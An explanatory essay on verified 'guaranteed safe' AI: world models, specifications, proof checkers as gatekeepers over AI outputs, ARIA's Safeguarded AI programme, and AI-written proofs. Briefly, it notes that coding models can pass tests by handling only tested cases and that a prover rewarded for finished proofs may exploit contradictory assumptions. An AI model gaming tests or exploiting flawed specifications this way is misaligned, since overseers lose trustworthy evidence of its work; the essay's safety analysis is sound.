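| Component | What it provides | A weak version | A strong version |
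|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predictions of what the system's outputs would cause | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
| Specification | A statement of which effects are acceptable | Ordinary language that a black-box model interprets | A hand-written formal definition of safety in full |
| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

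One of their examples is a machine that synthesises DNA. An AI system proposes a sequence, the world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification sets a limit on the risk of harmful use. The machine makes the sequence only if the verifier can show that the risk is below the limit. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier examines only its output.

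Dalrymple and colleagues separate the world model from the policy because they think the model may be much easier to make readable. In chess, for example, the rules fit on a page, but nobody can write out a strong player's policy.

They also show how an error in the world model weakens a proof. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably stays safe for n steps in the model then stays safe in reality with probability at least

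(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is about 90% after 100,000 steps. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches that point in under three hours. ε also has to be established by observation. By the rule of three, showing that the figure stays at 90% over a year of operation would take about 28 robot-years of records with no modelling errors, collected under conditions like those of later use.

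### Whether an adequate world model is possible

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model of the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and will at best cover rough approximations of the world over short periods. Even a complete theory of physics would not settle whether a new molecule poisons people, since that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues concede the point about toxicity.

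They have three replies. The first is that the world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can list a set of things they might do, and a plan must be safe for each of them. This helps avoid a false guarantee, but it can make the system useless. If the set includes a person suddenly running at the patrol robot from behind a crate, the verifier may reject every plan that takes the robot near anyone.

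They also argue that an AI system could endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require an accurate model of the world. They conclude that if such a system is possible, so is an adequate model. I think this reply is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might follow. The dangerous system's model could also be spread across billions of parameters in a form that no verifier can use.

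Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. Testers who approve a chatbot also assume, often without saying so, that future users' prompts will resemble the test prompts. This is a good reason to state assumptions, but stating them doesn't make them true. An engineer who can't write an accurate model of a hospital ward can still run a supervised trial there, which would include the effects missing from the model.

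The objection is weakest where the relevant world is small and artificial. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or synthesisers that can't make listed pathogens. A list of pathogens is much easier to formalise than "harm", but a guarantee based on it wouldn't cover pathogens missing from the list.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

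The largest attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it from its start in 2024. Its original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for deploying powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

The programme has since cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million set aside for machine learning has gone into open-source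 tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann has since taken over as director and Dalrymple is an adviser. ARIA has also dropped the next funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theory projects as finished and others as active. It also lists open funding for teams that build and verify security-critical software. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

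ARIA says its programme's move to software is urgent because AI is making cyberattacks easier. Software is also the area where world models are easiest to write, since a processor's behaviour is documented, unlike a hospital's. Formal methods had already succeeded there before AI could help. In an American military research programme, software that included seL4, a verified operating-system core, withstood skilled attackers, even on a manned helicopter.

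### What cheap proofs change

The labor that proofs require used to be a strong objection to all these plans. The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and Klein and colleagues (2009) estimated that the work specific to its proof took about 11 person-years.

The effort needed to write proofs is now falling fast. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs for a computer to check. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after days of computing. Ammann hopes that AI tools will also reduce the work of writing proofs about software, which has so far grown too fast with the size of the system.

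Nobody has to trust the AI system for this to work, because even when a proof is hard to find, a small program can check each step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a program can be written in a few hundred lines of code. In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple points out that this also makes a proof a better training signal than a set of tests. A coding model can pass tests by handling only the cases they contain, but a proof has to cover every case.

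AI provers can also avoid some of the explosion of cases that limits model checkers. Take the robot that has to stop before a wall, with speed v and d free cells ahead. A prover might propose the condition that describes the shield's safe states,

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

If the robot brakes from a speed of at least 1, its new speed is v − 1 and it moves v − 1 cells, which leaves

d − (v − 1) ≥ v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2.

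This is the same condition at the new speed, so a robot that starts out safe can always brake without hitting the wall. The argument covers every speed and distance, while a model checker would have to work through them one by one. Finding a suitable condition is the difficult part, and AI systems are becoming good at it.

Olympiad problems are a favourable case, however, because mathematicians agree on what each problem means, and people translated the problems into formal language before AlphaProof began. There is no agreed definition of harm, so an engineer who wants a proof that a care robot never causes harm has no formal statement to start from. AlphaProof's success is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to find proofs than about how hard it is to guarantee safety.

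Ammann argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to examine. A checker accepts any valid proof, including a proof of the wrong statement. If the engineers' assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them, and a prover rewarded for finished proofs may find the contradiction before the engineers do. The resulting certificate would be correct but would provide no information about the robot.

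The world model can also be wrong without any visible sign. Suppose the robot is moving at speed 3 with 3 free cells ahead, which the condition allows, and the floor is wet. It brakes, but its speed stays at 3 for one more step, so it reaches the last free cell and can't stop there. The proof is still valid. A single drive across a wet floor would reveal the problem, but further proofs would not, because they would rely on the same model.

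AI can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it criticise drafts and produce cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. Such a tool might have shown the developers of the smart home that refused to evacuate people in the dark the problem of a fire at night before they installed anything. They would still have had to agree on a rule, which they could not do when they eventually found the fault.
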